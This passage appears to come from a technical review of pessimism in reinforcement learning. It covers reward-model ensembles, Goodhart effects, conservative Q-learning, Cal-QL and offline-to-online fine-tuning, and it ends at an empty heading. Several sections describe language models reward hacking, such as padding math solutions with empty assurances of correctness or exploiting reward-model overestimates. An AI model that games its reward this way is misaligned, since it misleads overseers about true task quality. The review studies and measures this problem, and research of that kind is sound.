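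### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on GSM8K without the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator model was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when training went on much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or kept repeating the final answer.

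The reward rose more smoothly when it was averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy still collapsed late in training. These evaluators differed from one another far more than five copies of T5 with different seeds, yet most of them gave high rewards to the same bad solutions.

The reward was the plain average of the evaluators' log-probabilities for "Yes", which already gives a lot of weight to a single low probability. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%, whereas the ordinary average of the four probabilities is about 75%. Using the minimum would give the low probability even more weight, but Rentschler and Roberts did not test it.

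Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked better than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

### Rare but very large errors

Afrin and Shihab's bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Without that assumption, strong selection can do much more harm, because it favors the highest-scoring answers, which include the largest overestimates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero.

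Suppose all answers are equally good, and the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t² for any t above 1. The new language model behaves like the original, except that one answer in 200 comes from those overrated by more than 1,000 points. These errors average 2,000 points, so the average score rises by about 2,000 / 200 = 10 points. The KL divergence is only

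0.005 · log(0.005 / 0.000001) + 0.995 · log(0.995) = 0.038.

The language model could instead give five answers in a million that the reward model overrates by more than a million points. The average score would rise by the same 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only 0.00007, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage this. If the errors followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

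When reward models' errors are independent, taking the minimum of their scores protects against rare, large errors in individual models much better than taking the mean. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with the 1/t² tail. A single huge error can raise the mean, so the mean error still has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of exceeding 100 points. The minimum error exceeds 100 points only if all five errors do, which has a chance of 1 in 10²⁰. If the five models share the same error, the chance is 1 in 10,000 under either rule.

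The reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested did not seem to have heavy tails. An automated search for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate found some that scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary answers, but this text was extremely improbable. A language model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward on average.

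However, reward hacking does not require a heavy tail. Accuracy still collapsed with Rentschler and Roberts's reward, which had a fixed upper limit because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some newer methods get around the problem of shared errors by not relying on disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and train it further to minimise

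average score of best-of-n answers − average score of ordinary answers + β · error on the preference data.

The first two terms lower the scores of the answers that selection favours, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the ratings of the actions its policy favours. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with the human preferences. The table shows how often another language model rated summaries produced after PPO above human-written ones.

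| Reward model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented a near-total collapse. But its best result was almost the same as the ordinary model's with a KL penalty, so on this task it replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. Using both lowered the win rate, which looks like overcaution. Pessimism helped more when the task was writing positive film reviews, where Xu and colleagues knew the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

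In best-of-n selection, true quality often rises and then falls as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. A developer could choose n at that point, but would need some measure of true quality to find it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead subtract a penalty for unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. It predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error can serve as the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each answer is selected from 512 candidates. The small network learned only from GSM8K, and the other two datasets contain harder problems.

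| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On the harder two, the reward model's scores had become misleading, so the penalty worked best without them, and choosing the most typical answer was better than choosing the highest-scoring one.

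Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the solution the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first.

The method also depends on measuring the right kind of unfamiliarity. Yu and colleagues tried a version on GSM8K in which the small network predicted the output of a random network. At its best setting, accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the main method and 71.2% with no penalty. But this setting lowered peak accuracy across all numbers of candidates from 78.9% to 78.1%. A more accurate predictor did not help, because it also predicted the signals for unusual answers well and so failed to penalise them.

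### When pessimistic ensembles do worse

Some studies show a pessimistic ensemble doing worse than the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results are the most consistent example, although the differences were at most 2.4 percentage points. Their PPO results are less consistent. On the helpfulness task, with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, the mean minus the standard deviation scored 0.64 and the plain mean scored 1.22 when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. When they had different fine-tuning seeds, the mean minus the standard deviation scored higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.04.

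In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) provide evidence of a larger gap. They built a reward model that merges several specialised parts into one network, and trained language models against two versions of it. GPT-4.1 nano then compared these models' answers with those of language models trained in other ways, including against ensembles of four reward models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Fu and Xue's models won minus the percentage they lost, so a higher number means a weaker opponent.

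| Opponent | Margin of version 1 | Margin of version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | +4.9 | +7.1 |
| Single reward model | +6.7 | +15.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | −5.3 | +4.4 |
| Ensemble, penalised mean | +6.9 | +10.2 |
| Ensemble, minimum | +17.4 | +16.8 |

The minimum was the weakest opponent for both versions. It appears to have done much worse than the mean, and perhaps worse than a single reward model or no reinforcement learning. But Fu and Xue did not compare these opponents with one another or give error margins. The result also conflicts with Coste and colleagues' finding that the minimum matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty.

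There is little other evidence that a pessimistic ensemble can do worse than a single model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results on helpfulness, taking the minimum of five small reward models fine-tuned with different seeds gave a win rate of 72.5%, against 72.7% for a single model. The ensemble's average score was slightly higher, so the two effectively tied.

None of these cases counts as a reversal, because the studies compare average quality rather than the worst answers. In the best-of-n tests on GSM8K, every method got more than 10% of the problems wrong, so accuracy, like the antmaze success rates, could not show a reversal at the 10% level. The evaluator models in the two 2023 studies scored each answer individually, which would be enough to calculate a CVaR, but both studies report only averages and win rates.

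## When does conservative offline training choose worse actions?

Conservative offline training leads an agent to choose worse actions when the penalty on a harmful action is too small, or when a good action is rare in the data and receives too large a penalty. The case for pessimism is still strong, because a valid penalty limits how much the agent can lose by choosing an action it overrates.

### What a valid lower bound guarantees

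Take a one-step problem in which each action a has a true average reward μ(a), an estimate m(a) and an uncertainty allowance b(a). Suppose every allowance is valid, meaning that no estimate is off by more than its allowance in either direction. The pessimistic agent picks the action p with the highest lower bound, m − b. If a* is the action that is truly best, then

μ(p) ≥ m(p) − b(p) ≥ m(a*) − b(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2b(a*).

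The left step holds because p's allowance is valid, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher lower bound than p. The right step holds because the estimate for a* is at most b(a*) too low. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best action's allowance. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof and calls the result folklore.

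The limit on the loss doesn't depend on the other actions' allowances, so a thousand untested actions with huge allowances don't raise it. If a risk-neutral agent picks action g for its high estimate, the same reasoning limits its loss only to b(a*) + b(g), and g often has little data and a large b(g).

Suppose the best action is worth 10, with an estimate of 9 and an allowance of 2. Its lower bound is 7, so if the lower bounds are correct, whatever the agent picks is worth at least 7. Suppose there is also a harmful action worth −20, with an estimate of 8 and an allowance of only 0.5. Its lower bound is 7.5, so the agent picks it and loses 30 points relative to the best action. The guarantee fails because the harmful action's true value is below its lower bound. In general, if the error for the chosen action exceeds its allowance by x, the limit on the loss rises to 2b(a*) + x, where b(a*)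 is the best action's allowance. In this example, the limit is 4 + 27.5 = 31.5. A risk-neutral agent would have picked the best action, since its estimate is higher. If both rewards are fixed, this is a reversal. An ensemble can produce an allowance that is too small in this way when its members share an error.

The guarantee covers only the quantity the agent estimates. If m and b refer to CVaR, the chosen action's true CVaR is within 2b(a*) of the best available. But if they refer to average reward, the agent can choose an action with a much worse tail even when every allowance is valid. In one version of the ten-run example, the long route is better on both measures, with an average of 4.5 and a CVaR of 1, against 3 and −26 for the short route. If both averages are estimated exactly but the long route is rare in the data, its allowance might be 3 and the short route's 0.5. The lower bounds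 are then 1.5 and 2.5, so the pessimistic agent takes the short route. This lowers its average reward by 1.5, well within the guaranteed limit of 6, but gives it a CVaR of −26 instead of 1.

### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

Overestimates and underestimates do unequal harm. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that an agent choosing by estimated value loses at most

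min over options (shortfall from the best + underestimate) + max over options (overestimate).

The minimum is small as long as one good option has a roughly correct estimate, but the maximum is small only if no option has a large overestimate. When the options are whole policies, there are far more than the data can cover, and most are bad. Buckman and colleagues argue that an agent that takes its estimates at face value will therefore probably select a bad policy that it overrates.

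They also show what partial pessimism achieves. If the agent subtracts a fraction α of each policy's uncertainty, the limit on its loss relative to an optimal policy is

(1 + α) · uncertainty of the optimal policy + (1 − α) · largest uncertainty of any policy.

With uncertainties of 1 and 50, the limit is 51 without pessimism, 26.5 at α = 0.5, and 2 at α = 1.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which risk-neutral choice fails even though the best action makes up most of the dataset. That action always pays 0.5, while every other action pays 1 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing. If twenty of these other actions appear once each in the data, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one paid 1. The risk-neutral agent then picks it and gets 0.25 on average. More records of the best action don't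 help, because its estimate is already exact. Choosing by a lower confidence bound rules out such lucky actions.

### When other rules do as well

Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism has no advantage by a common standard, the worst case over all problems with a given number of tries per action. They studied rules that choose the action with the highest

average reward + w / √(number of tries),

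where w is negative for a pessimist, zero for a risk-neutral agent and positive for an optimist. As long as w isn't too large in either direction, every such rule has the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. If the least-tried action happens to be the best, the pessimist misses it, and if it is bad, the optimist takes it.

This tie means less than it seems to, because the limit proven for all these rules depends on the least-tried action. With two actions and average rewards between 0 and 1, the limit rules out nothing until each action has been tried about 200 times. It is therefore uninformative for datasets with nearly untested actions, which are the ones pessimism was designed for.

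The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the frequently tried actions include a good one, while optimism does well if all the bad actions have many tries and the good ones have few. When Xiao and colleagues simulated problems with two actions, pessimism and optimism were each the best rule on half of them. As they added actions, pessimism quickly became the best rule on nearly all the problems. By their formula, if five out of ten actions are picked at random to be tried frequently, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism at least 99.6% of the time. The frequently tried actions in real records are rarely a random selection, because people tend to repeat what works, which should favour pessimism further.

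Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, including a pessimistic one, there is a problem on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than some other reasonable rule. They defend pessimism with a different standard, which compares a rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. Pessimism is nearly optimal by that standard, while the risk-neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly.

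Pessimism can also do worse than imitation. Rashidinejad and colleagues classify one-step problems by the best action's share of the data. If the share is at most a half, the pessimistic lower-bound rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and its worst-case loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. If the share is above a half, imitation, which picks the most common action, does far better. With 100 records and a share of 80%, the average loss from imitation is at most 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

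The lower-bound rule behaves like imitation when its penalty is very heavy and like risk-neutral choice when the penalty is very light. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is optimal on both kinds of dataset. This conflict disappears, up to logarithmic factors, once the agent faces two or more different situations, and they conjecture that it also disappears in problems with many steps.

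All of these results concern average reward, so they can't show a reversal.

### The conservative Q-learning objective

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't calculate an allowance for each action. It trains the critic Q to minimise

c · (E_π[Q] − E_β[Q]) + ½ · E_data[(Q − y)²].

The first term is the penalty described earlier. It pushes down E_π[Q], the average rating of the learned policy's actions, and pushes up E_β[Q], the average rating of actions from the policy that collected the data. The squared term trains the critic in the usual way, pulling each prediction towards its target y.

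In a one-step problem with a separate rating for each action, training subtracts the implied penalty of π/β − 1, multiplied by c:

Q(a) = y(a) − c · (π(a)/β(a) − 1).

Suppose 90% of the data show action A and 10% show action B, the policy takes each half the time, and c is 1. The rating of B falls by 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 points, and the rating of A rises by 0.44. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the ratings fall by 1.78 points. This average deduction is never negative.

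Kumar and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough to cover the sampling error, the policy's predicted return is no higher than its true return. This bound applies only to the average of the critic's ratings over the policy's actions. Individual ratings can still be too high, especially for actions that are common in the data. If one of these common actions is dangerous and the critic already overrates it, the penalty makes the overestimate worse.

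Without E_β[Q], the lower bound holds for every action but is much looser. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on a simulated hopping robot. The table gives the predicted return minus the true return.

| Data | CQL | CQL without E_β[Q] | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

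Even the lowest estimate from twenty ordinary critics was far too high, so some correction was clearly necessary. Correction also greatly improved performance with medium data. CQL adds its penalty to an existing algorithm called SAC, so SAC is a fairly clean baseline. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, SAC scored 0.8 on the hopper with medium data, and CQL scored 58.0. On the walker with the same kind of data, SAC scored 0.9 and CQL scored 79.2. With data from a random policy, the penalty made little difference on either robot.

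CQL can still underestimate too much, because its penalty depends on how common an action is rather than on how accurately the data determine its value. An action tried 1,000 times in 100,000 records gets the same penalty as one tried once in 100, although its estimate is far more accurate. The penalty weight c should shrink as data accumulate, but CQL uses the same c for all actions. Deductions at later states also lower the targets for earlier ones, so they accumulate as errors do.

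Too strong a penalty can cause a reversal even when the data are accurate. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for departing from the data policy. For a one-step choice, the penalty is

c · Σ π(a) · (π(a)/β(a) − 1).

In the route example, suppose the data policy took the short route 90% of the time and the long one 10%, and the estimated averages of 3 and 4.5 are exact. With c = 1, the best policy by this objective takes the long route only 17% of the time. Its CVaR at 20% is about −21, while a risk-neutral agent always takes the long route and has a CVaR of 1. The CQL agent would take the long route every time only if c were 0.075 or less.

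Buckman and colleagues identify the underlying weakness in a related family of algorithms, which penalise a policy for differing from the one that collected the data. Unlike the allowance in a lower confidence bound, this penalty doesn't vanish as the estimates improve, so these algorithms may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Less conservative estimates

Two papers from 2026 try to make the penalty less blunt. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps the CQL penalty but changes the critic's target. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then the critic's prediction. The paper instead uses a weighted average of targets with one, two, three or more recorded rewards before the prediction, and the weights shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step.

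The recorded rewards come from the data policy's actions, so the critic evaluates a mixture that follows the data policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. This mixture stays closer to the data, so a milder penalty is enough to prevent overestimates. Kim and Oh prove that, apart from sampling error, the mixture with their critic's highest rating has an average return at least as high as the data policy's. They also report better scores than one-step methods on standard robot tasks, and less sensitivity to c.

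The drawback is that the mixture's performance depends on the quality of the data policy. The proven limit on the loss contains a term that grows with λ and the distance between the data policy and the best policy. In the route example with λ = 0.5, the mixture could take the long route at most 55% of the time.

*Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Iwaki and Osogami, 2026) addresses distributional critics. CODAC, the conservative method that did worse than its risk-neutral version on one walker dataset, subtracts the same amount from every quantile of an action's predicted returns. This lowers the CVaR by exactly as much as the average and leaves the predicted spread unchanged, so the penalty doesn't restore any spread the critic has missed.

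Iwaki and Osogami show that quantile estimates are least accurate where returns are sparse, which is usually in the tails. In a large sample of n returns, the standard error of the quantile at level τ is at most

√(τ(1 − τ)) / (f · √n),

where f is the density of returns at that quantile. For normal returns with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 1.25/√n at the median and 3.7/√n at the 1% quantile. A penalty that is large enough for the tail is therefore about three times too large for the middle. Their method trains ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement at each quantile separately.

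On a simulated inventory task, this raised the average return from CODAC's 434.5 to 491.1 and the CVaR at 10% from 361.9 to 427.8. The result covers only one task, and the gain may come from the ensemble, which only the new method used, rather than from the uneven penalty. The method also misses any tail error that all ten critics share.

### When the penalty varies in the wrong way

An equal penalty on every action never changes which action is chosen. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) extend this idea to situations missing from the training data. They argue that generalisation depends less on the amount of pessimism than on whether the pessimism respects the symmetries of the task.

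Their test uses a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle. The hand has to reach the centre, so the same joint movements work from every shoulder position. They trained a network to reproduce pessimistic ratings at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at other positions. The deductions that made the ratings pessimistic were the same at all four positions in one version and differed between them in the other. The best possible return is about 1.

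| Largest deduction | Symmetric: test return | Asymmetric: test return | Asymmetric: training return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

In the row for a deduction of 1, both networks performed perfectly at the training positions, but the one with asymmetric deductions did much worse elsewhere. In the last row, the asymmetric network had also failed to learn the training positions properly. Weltevrede and colleagues prove for infinitely wide networks that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without hurting generalisation, provided the best action's rating stays far enough above the others. They also prove that on some problems a mild but asymmetric penalty does worse than an extreme symmetric one.

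They chose these deductions by hand. In real offline training, the dataset determines them, and a dataset that covers some positions better than others produces an uneven penalty. To counter this, Weltevrede and colleagues trained an offline agent on data from a single shoulder position and added a loss that required the same output for rotated copies of each situation. With mixed-quality data, the loss raised the average test return from 0.34 to 0.96, compared with 0.68 when they only added the rotated copies to the training data. The remedy requires someone to know the symmetry in advance, and they tested it only on this task.

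### When the penalty covers the wrong error

Some offline agents first learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and then practise inside it. Model errors accumulate with each step, so each practice run starts from a recorded situation and lasts only a few steps. Training also penalizes the agent wherever the model is uncertain. If model errors were the only danger, a perfect model would be ideal and the agent would need no penalty.

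Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduces every penalty based on model uncertainty to zero. The table gives scores for MOBILE, the best earlier method that uses such a penalty, and for their own method, RAVL.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
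|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The established method collapsed on most datasets when it was given a perfect model, because its practice runs are short. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most one unit per step, and each practice run starts from a recorded position between 0 and 2. In three steps the agent can get as far as 5, but it can reach positions beyond 4 only on the last step. It never acts from those positions, so the critic never updates its ratings of them. The critic still uses those ratings in the targets for earlier steps. If one rating happens to be too high, the error spreads to the ratings of earlier positions, and the agent learns to seek out the overrated position.

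To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional task with the same failure. Correcting the critic's values only at these edge-of-reach states affected 0.4% of the states in training and solved the problem completely. On the walker, errors in the model's rewards can't have been the cause, because the rewards in practice runs never exceeded 10 and would have had to reach about 10⁸ to explain the critic's predictions.

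The model-uncertainty penalty had worked largely by accident, because models tend to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. RAVL instead penalises the critic's uncertainty by using the lowest of several critics' predictions in each target. Sims and colleagues note that models for these robot tasks are unusually accurate. Where models are less accurate, an agent may need protection against both model and critic errors.

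The collapse came after a penalty disappeared, so it isn't evidence that pessimism itself is harmful. But it does show that a penalty can produce good scores without correcting the error its designers had in mind. Improving the model may therefore remove the agent's only protection against a different error.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Offline training can also have the opposite effect by accident, making an agent much safer than its reward would suggest. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on datasets whose rewards they had deliberately set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. On several hopper and walker datasets, agents trained with these wrong rewards performed well, and in a few cases beat agents trained with the true reward. Some also avoided falling for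 longer than the policy that had collected the data, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' pessimism and the way the data was recorded. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plans ahead to avoid situations that are missing from the data. On the hopper and walker, a recording ends when the robot falls, so the data contains nothing after a fall, and the agent can remain in familiar situations only by staying upright. Plain imitation doesn't have this effect, because it copies recorded actions regardless of where they lead.

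Li and colleagues also prove that if the data contain only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will stay safe with high probability whatever the reward. They tested this on a set of safety tasks by deleting every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost and then running two ordinary offline algorithms. Safety costs were generally low, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle, and the results were comparable to those of specialised safety methods. They call these results preliminary.

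How well pessimism protects against wrong rewards depends on the data and the algorithm. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps whether the robot runs well or badly, so staying within the data doesn't favour good behaviour. Agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Diverse data also weakened the protection, because they offer many ways to stay in familiar situations, some of them bad. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on all the walker datasets except the expert one, while two provably pessimistic algorithms did much better.

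Li and colleagues warn that bias in the data can also lead an agent to the wrong behaviour even when it is trained on the correct reward. Suppose a company records its test cars but stops each recording when the driver pulls over because of a fault. The data then show cars that keep driving, but not what happens after one stops. A pessimistic agent treats pulling over as risky because its outcome is unknown, and avoids it even when the engine is failing. A risk-neutral agent might rate pulling over more favourably and stop in time.

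## What happens when a conservatively trained policy goes on learning?

A conservatively trained agent often gets worse before it improves when it starts learning from its own actions. In robot simulations, one well-supported cause is that offline training has pushed the critic's ratings too low. A 2026 experiment with a language model appeared to show a related danger, that more conservative preference training leads to more reward hacking later, but its design cannot establish this.

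Developers often train an agent on a fixed dataset and then let it keep learning online, where it acts, observes the results and updates its policy and critic. This offline-to-online training avoids an initial period of random behaviour, which can be expensive or dangerous, and gives the agent a chance to correct its offline mistakes.

### How low ratings mislead an agent

Suppose a familiar action returns 10 points and another returns 5. Conservative training has pushed both ratings 8 points too low, to 2 and −3. The ranking is still correct, so the error does no harm offline. Online, the agent occasionally tries the second action and gets 5 points. Training raises that action's rating towards 5, and once the rating passes 2, the agent prefers the worse action. Its return then falls from 10 to 5 until new data correct the familiar action's rating too.

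Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation in *Cal-QL* after studying conservative Q-learning (CQL) on a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL reached about half the maximum score offline, lost much of it when online training began, and needed many more steps to recover it. Before the switch, its critic's average value estimate was far below the true return. Performance recovered while the estimates rose to the right range.

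That timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Kim and Oh provide better evidence, because they varied the strength of the penalty. When they trained an agent with CQL and then switched to SAC, which has no such penalty, a stronger offline penalty led to a more severe drop.

### A floor under the ratings

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy is to stop the penalty from pushing ratings below a floor. They call a critic calibrated if its average rating for the learned policy's actions is at least V_μ, the true average return of some reference policy. For the reference they use the policy that collected the data, because they can estimate its value from the recorded returns. The CQL penalty then becomes

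c · (E_π[max(Q, V_μ)] − E_β[Q]).

If a rating Q is below V_μ, the maximum equals V_μ regardless of Q, so the penalty no longer lowers the rating. In the example, a reference policy worth 6 points would keep the familiar action's rating at about 6 or above, so the action worth 5 could not overtake it. An action worth 7 still could, because the floor protects the agent only from switching to something worse than the reference policy.

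The method keeps some pessimism because overestimates also cost reward. Nakamoto and colleagues split the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible return, V*, into two parts:

(V* − max Q) + (max Q − V_π).

Here max Q is the critic's highest estimate of return, and V_π is the policy's true average return. Calibration limits the first part, and conservatism limits the second, which is overestimation.

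The tests of Cal-QL covered eleven tasks, including ant mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after online training. Shortfall is the average distance from a perfect score during online training, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pen task, the robotic hand must turn a pen to a given position.

| Method | All tasks: score | All tasks: shortfall | Pen: score | Pen: shortfall |
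|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 → 71 | 0.41 | 55 → 13 | 0.86 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 → 29 | 0.69 | 48 → 10 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid RL, no offline training | 24 at the end | 0.82 | 54 at the end | 0.56 |
| Cal-QL | 44 → 90 | 0.22 | 79 → 99 | 0.11 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the eleven tasks. Dropping the penalty at the switch to further training did more harm on average than keeping it, so removing pessimism does not solve the problem once the critic's ratings are distorted.

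The pen task comes closest to a reversal. Hybrid RL, which uses the offline data but no conservative penalty, did better than CQL there, even counting Hybrid RL's untrained early runs. But both agents failed too often for these scores to show a difference in the lower tail, and CQL did much better than Hybrid RL on all the tasks combined.

The floor matters most when the data are narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues built an ant-maze dataset using a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. On these data, CQL's ratings were much too low and its agent never recovered from the early drop, while Cal-QL's agent had no drop. With a diverse dataset for the same maze, the floor almost never took effect and the two methods performed alike.

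### Training without the old data

Nakamoto and colleagues kept training on a mixture of old and new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old data in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* and found that even Cal-QL performed worse after the switch to online training. On one kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell to nearly zero and didn't recover, while Cal-QL recovered but hardly improved on its offline result.

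They attribute the drop to a downward spiral in the ratings. A new run soon reaches situations that the critic rates much too low, and those ratings enter the critic's training targets. If a step earns no reward and leads to a situation worth 10 points that the critic rates at 1, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for that step is 0.99. Training therefore lowers a rating that may have been roughly correct, and the error spreads to earlier steps. Old data would counteract this by still supplying targets from familiar situations.

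Zhou and colleagues address this by collecting 5,000 steps with the offline policy before changing anything, then training on the new data with an ordinary online algorithm and no conservative penalty. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. In a peg-insertion task on a real robot arm, the offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of data collection and 7 minutes of training, the updated policy succeeded in all 20.

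Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, drop the offline critic. They train the policy by imitation and start a new critic just before online training. This method matched or beat the usual approach for four algorithms, and on one difficult task the inherited critic's ratings stayed low while the new critic's rose. But none of the four algorithms has an explicit conservative penalty, and the paper suggests that the low ratings come from datasets full of failed attempts. The method also changes how the policy learns offline, so the new critic may not account for the whole gain.

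### Other explanations for the drop

The early dip may also have causes other than low ratings. *OGPO* (2026), which describes a method for fine-tuning robot policies, reports the same dip, along with critic ratings that swung between too high and too low. Either error could destabilise training.

In *SMAC*, De Lara and Shkurti (2026) offer a rival explanation. They conclude that offline training tends to end at good weights that are separated from the online solution by a region of weights that perform poorly. They took an agent's weights before and after online training and tested blends of the two. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the blends from every established method they tried, including Cal-QL on tasks where it applied, did worse than the starting agent. Performance under the same methods also dropped early in training. On the hopper, three of four methods had neither a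 dip between the endpoints nor an early drop.

More data did not solve the problem in the experiments, even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy. Training need not follow the straight line between two sets of weights, and a distorted critic could drive the agent into the valley, so the two explanations are compatible.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tried to prevent the drop by slowing changes to the critic, and performance still collapsed. Slowing changes to the policy worked better. Their policy maximises

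average rating − w(t) · KL divergence from the offline policy,

where the weight w(t) falls steadily to zero as online training proceeds. Without this penalty, the agent collapsed early on all three tasks in the ablation. With a constant penalty it was stable, but on two of the tasks its final performance suffered. A policy that changes slowly gives the critic time to correct its ratings before the agent acts on them, which may be why the method works.

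Staying close to the offline policy helps only if that policy is worth preserving. In ANCHOR's tests, the benefit was small when the starting policy was poor. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied 63 combinations of task, data and offline algorithm. They predicted that an agent should stay close to its offline policy if that policy earns more than the dataset's average run, and should keep using the dataset if it earns less. The results matched this prediction in 45 cases and were the opposite in three.

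### The "Pessimism's Paradox" experiment

Language models go through a similar sequence when developers train them first on a fixed set of preferences and then with a learned reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a more conservative first stage causes more reward hacking in the second.

Their first stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that need no separate reward model. For each pair of answers it minimises

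−log σ(β · [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The probabilities p and p₀ come from the model in training and the original model, and σ converts any number into a probability. If β is large, a small move away from the original model is enough to make the loss small, so a larger β means more conservative training.

Sahoo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, with β set to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. They then trained each version online against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The prompts were GSM8K problems, and accuracy on them served as the true reward.

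They measure hacking by the gap

learned(t) / (|learned(0)| + ε) − true(t) / (|true(0)| + ε),

where learned(t) and true(t) are the average rewards at step t, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the learned reward doubles from a positive starting value while accuracy stays the same, the gap is 2 − 1 = 1. The damage score adds up the gap over the run and counts negative values as zero. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

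### Does the result hold up?

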